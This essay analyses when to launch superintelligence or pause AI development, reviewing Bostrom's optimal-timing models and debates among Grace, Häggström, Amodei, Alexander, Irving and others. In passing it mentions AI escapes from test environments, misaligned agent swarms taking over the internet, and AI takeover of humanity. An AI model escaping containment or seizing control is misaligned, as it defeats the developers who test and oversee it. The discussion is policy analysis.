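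Bostrom does consider the possibility in the third row, that medicine might greatly extend life without superintelligence, though some readers thought he had neglected it. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of them would still be alive. He accepts that such a breakthrough could delay the best launch date considerably, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

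The best launch date also depends on how long a person expects to live. By the formula, in the baseline case, someone who expects to live another 10 years should wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch, because old and sick people have less to lose and can't wait for better odds.

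### If AI makes people richer but not longer-lived

In 2024 the economist Charles Jones modelled a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, and people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year gains 10 percent of a year's consumption and loses 1 percent of the value of a year of life, which equals 6 percent of a year's consumption. The gain exceeds the loss until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the planner should stop. How soon that happens depends on how much the extra consumption benefits people.

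| Benefit of doubling consumption | Best time to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same each time | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much each time | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

If the risk were 2 percent a year, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times, so the planner should not start in either case.

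In the second case, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of no more than 14 percent. Doubling everyone's remaining years would justify a risk of up to 50 percent, even if no one became richer. Extra consumption does less and less for people who already have plenty, but extra years give them more time to enjoy what they have. The tolerable risk in Jones's model therefore rises greatly when AI is assumed to reduce mortality, and a forecast of rapid economic growth is a much weaker reason to accept a risk of extinction than a forecast of longer lives.

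### When to pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it and use it in their work. After a few months, or perhaps a year or so, he expects progress to slow again because they will have solved the easier problems.

Suppose a finished system has a 20 percent risk, which falls at a rate of 90 percent a year for the first four months and 10 percent a year after that. Under the launch rule, it is worth waiting during the fast phase as long as the risk is above about 1 percent. After four months, the risk is down to 9 percent. Progress then slows, which raises that threshold to 19 percent. The risk is now below the threshold, so under the model it is best to launch immediately.

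In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years after the system exists and before its full release. It can even be worth speeding up the earlier stages to reach the productive phase sooner, and he sums up the overall approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This advice depends on safety research speeding up at that point and on the developer being able to study the finished system without losing control of it. The escapes from test environments in 2026 are a reason to doubt the second condition. If the system could do serious harm during testing, much of the danger would come before the recommended pause.

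Bostrom also models safety tests, each of which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20 percent risk therefore fails twice as often as one with a 10 percent risk, but it still passes four times out of five. This makes the tests much better at identifying very dangerous systems than at distinguishing moderately risky ones from safer ones. They are still useful because the developer can launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures, instead of committing to a fixed date. They don't help if the developer has already decided to launch whatever the results.

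### Counting people who don't exist yet

The calculations so far count only the remaining years of people alive today as lost in an extinction. Counting future generations changes the answer more than anything else. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the stars in our part of the universe could support so many people that each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

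Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. The relative harm of the two errors also reverses, because a needless ten-year delay loses only ten years out of a billion, making a miss 100 million times as bad as a false alarm.

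Bostrom noted even then that someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age. The 2026 paper works out that balance.

Even someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival shouldn't always wait, because a war or an engineered disease could end civilisation first. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching. As Bostrom describes Binder's result, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. If safety means the chance that a launch succeeds, and the launch risk falls at a rate *k*, this condition becomes

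*p* = *h* / (*k* + *h*),

where *h* is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. This is the earlier rule with humanity's death rate in place of each person's, and with no background risk after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, it gives these results:

| Yearly extinction risk from other causes | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
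| 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years |

When only existing people counted, the launch point was a 19 percent risk, reached after 9.4 years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and the formula gives about 3 percent when the background risk is 0.3 percent a year. He also warned that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept larger gambles, so spreading AI safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. For example, if a new technique halved the launch risk without changing how quickly further research reduces it, a developer following Bostrom's rule for existing people would launch about six and a half years sooner, at the same 19 percent risk.

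Speed might also reduce the risk from other technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that accelerating technology in general can make a catastrophe less likely, because society spends less time at each dangerous stage and sooner becomes rich enough to sacrifice more for safety. They make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration adds to the danger. The second exception matters for AI because rushing to build superintelligence could directly increase the chance that it goes wrong.

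A longer wait can be justified even if people care less about the future than the 2003 argument requires. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's model assuming people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for existing people is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Accepting 1,008 years instead extends the wait to 11 years, which by the model's formula cuts the risk at launch from about 19 percent to 6 percent. In every case the reader tried, the delay grew by at least four years.

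Around the launch date that is best for existing people, the gains and losses to them from waiting longer nearly cancel. Launching a few years after that date harms them only slightly, while each of those years removes a lot of risk for everyone who comes after them. Anyone who gives future people even modest weight should therefore treat Bostrom's waits as minimums.

### Would an AI civilisation count as a loss?

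The case for a long delay usually assumes that an AI catastrophe would destroy the future. Some opponents of delay argue that AI systems that killed or displaced humanity could go on to build a civilisation of their own. If their lives had as much value as ours, little would be lost. On this view, the argument for delay depends on caring about the human species in particular, which many utilitarians would reject as a prejudice. The main trade-off would then be between deaths caused by a takeover and deaths caused by a delay, as in Bostrom's model for existing people.

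The objection is right about the assumption, but has less force than it seems unless AI civilisation would be almost exactly as good as ours. If it would be 90 percent as good, an AI takeover would lose a tenth of the future's value, and reducing the probability of takeover by one percentage point would still justify a delay of a million years.

The case for delay disappears only if an AI civilisation has at least as much expected value as a human one. Nobody knows whether future AI systems will be conscious, or whether they will want anything worth having. Opponents of delay reply that an AI civilisation might also be better than ours. But people can expect their descendants to share many of their values, and they have much less reason to expect that of an AI that has killed everyone. This argument will satisfy people who judge the future by human values, but not strict utilitarians.

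A supporter of acceleration in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised a different objection, that giving full weight to so many possible people leaves almost none for the billions alive today. This is a good reason to doubt the 100-million cost ratio, but it doesn't justify ignoring future people altogether. The 10 percent test shows how much even limited concern for them matters.

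### Is a longer average life enough to justify the risk?

Another reader pointed out that, according to one of Bostrom's footnotes, the probability of disaster can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people, with long lives for the rest. Most people would find that trade abhorrent, but the 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

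Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. The later models include some of what this one leaves out. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same. The reader answered that the objection applies at lower risks too. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the model's optimal launch date comes while there is still a 32 percent chance of killing everyone.

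The distinction between killing and allowing progress is weak here, because a developer who went ahead at a 32 percent risk would impose that risk on everyone else. The comparison with surgery fails for the same reason, since people could not opt out of a failed launch the way a patient can refuse an operation.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes consent central to his criticism of Bostrom's paper, and finds it shocking that the paper doesn't mention it. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable condition. A majority's consent would still leave a minority exposed to a risk it had rejected. A long ban would also go against the wishes of some of the sick and old, who would take the gamble if they could, but it would leave them with the lives they would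 have had anyway.

Häggström also objects that the model measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider what people want for their families, and suggests that the effects roughly cancel, since old people may want a delay for their grandchildren while young people want an earlier launch for their parents. As Häggström points out, this covers only relatives who are already alive, so it leaves out anyone who wants humanity to continue after their own family is gone.

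Replying to similar objections from readers, Bostrom said that concern for existing people may be only one part of a sensible moral view and that he wouldn't defend it as the whole. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critics agreed but answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

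Häggström anticipated this defence and called it a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The paper partly supports his charge, since it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without limiting the claim to the interests of people alive today. But it also says that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and it lists many ways in which attempts to pause could backfire, such as driving the work to less careful developers. Bostrom had planned a companion analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, but left it for future work that he said "might never get done".

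## Can a pause be undone more easily than a catastrophe?

Bostrom's timing models assume that people who wait can still launch when they are ready. If a pause in AI development can also be ended when people are ready, that is a strong reason to lean towards pausing, because a government that stopped AI needlessly could let companies start again, but nobody could undo a catastrophe that killed everyone.

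In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares fearing such a long pause to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again. She also calls the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" next to those of regulating it too little. She isn't very worried about badly written rules either, because she expects most of them just to slow AI down by accident, which she considers the milder mistake.

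Grace admits she may be missing something. Restarting after a pause would take money, political permission and a way to tell when it was time, and a rival might have taken the lead by then.

### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Three weeks later, wolajacy (2026) made the opposite case in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. wolajacy attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and to growing investment, which depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. Investors take fright easily, as wolajacy thinks they did during the recent scandal over Jensen Huang, the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia. wolajacy therefore argues that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little funding, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction, because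 without it everyone alive today will die anyway.

Even if that last claim is right, it doesn't rule out a pause. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and that a pause would cut the risk to 10 percent but might become permanent. Give a successful launch a value of 1, extinction a value of 0 and a future without superintelligence a value of *s*. If *q* is the chance that the pause never ends, pausing is better when

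(1 − *q*) × 0.9 + *q* × *s* > 0.8.

| Value of a future without superintelligence | Pausing is better if the chance of a permanent halt is below |
|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 11% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 100% |

So even someone who considers a permanent halt as bad as extinction should accept the pause if the chance of it becoming permanent is below 11 percent. The limit is much lower if the pause barely reduces the risk. If it cut the risk only from 20 to 19 percent, the figure in the first row would be 1.2 percent.

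The argument therefore depends heavily on whether lost investment would make a halt permanent, and there is little evidence that it would. Anthropic's record stock market debut came in the same month as the Huang scandal, but a pause lasting years would be a much bigger shock, since companies that had borrowed to build data centres would have to repay the money without the new models they were counting on. However, wolajacy accepts that Moore's law would continue. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost $100 million in about 13 years, and far more people could afford one. AI research also recovered from the AI winters of the 1970s and around 1990. A long delay seems much more likely than a permanent halt, though it would matter a great deal to people who hope that AI will extend their lives.

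A pause can also leave companies with products to sell. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue, the supporter of a pause wants to slow the training of new models while people keep using existing ones. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving computing power out of research that makes models more capable. In their example, that research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing power, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. This would protect revenue, though probably not the share price of a company whose investors had expected much better models.

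Besides money, uncertainty about alignment can be an obstacle to restarting. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that we will never know whether we have solved alignment, so calls for a pause are really calls for a permanent stop. That is a good objection to a pause that ends only when someone proves AI safe, but a decision to restart requires only that the risk be below the threshold for acting. Decker points out that two people can never prove they understand each other, yet they communicate well enough. A pause could likewise end without proof if its designers said in advance what evidence would be enough. They could also set an end date, which would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted an extension.

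Voters might want a pause. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. A politician who ended a pause would get the blame for whatever happened next.

Enforcement could do more lasting harm. *AI pause will likely backfire*, from a debate in 2023, argues that any global authority strong enough to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. This is the most serious exception to Grace's view, because a permanent tyranny would be irreversible too. How much this exception matters depends on what the authority has to control. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) wants a pause to target AI chips. If that means monitoring the chips or switching them off, governments could reverse it quickly.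 Closing the chip factories would be harder to evade and might require less surveillance, but rebuilding them could take years.

### What happens if rivals keep going?

A country or company can end its own pause, but it can't undo the progress its rivals made in the meantime. Suppose the leading company is fairly careful, and there is a 10 percent chance of disaster if it builds superintelligence first. The chance is 20 percent if it stops and a less careful rival gets there first, and 5 percent if everyone stops for long enough to do more safety research. Pausing first then reduces the risk only if the chance that the others follow is above two-thirds. Below that, the leader gives up its influence over how the technology develops and makes a disaster more likely. Grace's argument that misguided rules mostly slow AI down doesn't cover this case.

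The same problem arises between countries. Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). If that gap were America's only advantage, a one-year pause would use it up.

Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues that the more important advantage is compute, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 percent of total compute and China 12 percent, a ratio of a little over six to one.

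Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so the American lab's research might be about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. If speed scales with the square root of compute, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with 29 percent of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute as the Chinese lab, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and have 43 percent left for safety, security and customers.

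The United States has a larger advantage in running AI systems. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over (8.5 units against China's 0.5). Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not slow progress much overall, because it could prevent setbacks like OpenAI's forced pauses and cancelled release. It would also give American labs time to protect their models. If security doesn't improve, China could steal the models and wipe out much of the lead overnight.

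Parrack considers three objections, and each has some force:

- China might pool its compute when American companies can't. If four American companies shared their country's compute equally, each would have 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project, which by the square-root rule makes research 1.5 times as fast. With RAND's figures, the advantage shrinks to about 1.3.
- Export controls on chips might fail. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes US policy as at a crossroads between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and expects something in between. Chip companies have a strong motive to sell, too. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) likens the pull of the Chinese market on Huang to that of Tolkien's One Ring.
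- The United States might lose its lead by accident. Suppose it leads by nine months and stops for twelve, so that China ends up three months ahead. At 1.9 times China's speed, American labs would draw level in a little over three months.

That last calculation is reassuring only if being ahead doesn't make research faster. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, a three-month lead could grow instead of shrinking. Parrack's argument is also about *pacing*, which means running research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. It gives good reason to think the United States can slow down without falling too far behind, but much weaker reason to think it could stop for years.

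### Is it enough to slow down at home?

Amodei also supports pacing, but called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he wrote, it would stop.

The first of these is an objection to pausing alone, so it doesn't apply to a pause that China joins and both sides can verify. Amodei himself wants the United States to seek coordination with China. The second applies to any pause, but a short pause delays the benefits only briefly. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the third, especially how long it would take to make AI safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

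Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down at home isn't enough. It wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the group thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing.

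The group also modelled some of the measures in Amodei's essay. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. If this applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay it by about two weeks if the company continued it. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates this. Delaying one stage may delay the final result much less, because other research continues in the meantime.

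By comparison, Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the compute for capability research at 15 percent would gain about a year. They think even this is not enough on its own and would use the year to set up something more durable.

Häggström is harsher. He had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the 14-day offer, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous systems, so six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks.

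These estimates are very uncertain, but they make it hard to believe that the steps Anthropic has announced so far would gain Amodei's year or two. If safety needs many years, as Lifland thinks, no plausible American lead would be long enough, and China would have to take part. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. The United States could therefore bargain with the compute advantage that makes pacing feasible, but that advantage is also among the things China would want a deal to change.

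### Should one company stop first?

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published a post called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for the view that companies worried about AI should stop even if they expect others to continue, that worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should restrict AI whatever their rivals do.

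Alexander would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments, but he thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to preserve a fallback he calls Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the most safety-minded companies would widen their lead, agree on a pause among themselves just before AI became extremely dangerous, and use the time to make one system safe. They would release it at the last possible moment before the others caught up. If those companies stopped now, they would lose the lead they need for this plan.

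Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a mutual pause may well fail and considers this Alexander's strongest point, but he expects that reasonable versions of SURA would, on balance, help even Plan C. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Plan C is equivalent to an open bid for dominance, because every competitor can think of itself as the good one, and if they all follow this reasoning, they all speed up. Alexander replied by acknowledging some risk that the safety-minded companies will fail to agree on a pause (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

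The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause, and that Alexander admits this deep in his post. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its frontier training runs and moves the staff to alignment research and products instead of firing them. The company defines the pause itself, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else, and it resumes training if the others don't pause too.

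The promise to resume limits how much the company loses if the alarm was false. Suppose a company is considering a 12-month pause. Each month costs it $2 billion if its rivals keep going and $0.5 billion if they stop too. If AI would have been harmless anyway, the pause costs the company:

| | Rivals follow at once | Rivals keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pause | $0 | $0 |
| Pause for 12 months whatever happens | $6 billion | $24 billion |
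| Pause, but resume after 2 months unless rivals follow | $6 billion | $4 billion |

Suppose that, if the danger is real, a pause by everyone would prevent $1 trillion of harm and a pause by one company would prevent none. If there is a 20 percent chance that rivals follow, the fixed 12-month pause is worthwhile only when the chance that the danger is real is above about 10 percent. With the promise to resume, the threshold is 2.2 percent.

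The promise also helps when the concern is who builds superintelligence first. In the earlier example, pausing alone required a 67 percent chance that the others would follow. If a failed two-month pause raised the risk of disaster only from 10 to 11 percent, a 17 percent chance would be enough.

Rivals may be less likely to follow a company that has promised to resume, because they can just wait two months. At a 5 percent chance of danger, Irving's kind of pause stops being worthwhile if the chance that rivals follow drops below about 8 percent. If the danger is very likely, a company might do better to commit itself fully, provided this persuades more rivals to join.

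If each company promised to pause if the others did, nobody would have to go first, but Irving disputes that getting such promises is always easier than persuading a company to pause. Companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and why, which they tend not to do. For example, if a rival cancelled its largest training run but continued with hundreds of small experiments, someone would have to decide whether that counts as a pause. Irving's own plan faces the same question when the two months are up. Outside evaluators with access like an employee's, which Amodei proposes, or the audited reports of compute use that Larsen and Dean want, would make it easier to answer.

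### Too early or badly designed?

Some objections to a pause are about its timing. Amodei thinks that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone significantly or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now considers models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, so a year's pause now would be worth much more than one then. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists restraint, progress in safety research and the ability to measure risk as things that make advanced AI safer. A pause that comes too early does little to improve safety research or risk measurement.

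Decker thinks even late 2026 is too early for a pause. He sees no realistic way AI could kill everyone for at least three years, so he thinks a pause now would waste the lead that careful companies will need later. He expects it to look as silly in hindsight as OpenAI's refusal in 2019 to release GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. But OpenAI released the full model later that year, so GPT-2 is also an example of an unnecessary precaution that was easy to reverse. The point about wasting the lead is stronger, at least against a pause that rivals don't join, but it depends on Decker's forecast. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Decker also expects serious damage from hacking, but doesn't think it would end civilisation.

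Objections to the design of a pause would apply just as much in 2030. They include lost investment, the lack of any condition for ending the pause, enforcement by an authority that nobody can restrain, and rivals who don't pause. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds the question of who is in charge. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the head of the company winning the race to set the pace. This is a reason to give the job to somebody else rather than a reason to go faster.

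Fixing the design of a pause can delay its start. Two governments might need years to agree on inspections, a test for ending the pause and limits on the enforcers' power, and dangerous systems could arrive before they finish. The AI Futures Project proposes pausing first and negotiating afterwards, which means starting with some of the design faults still in place.
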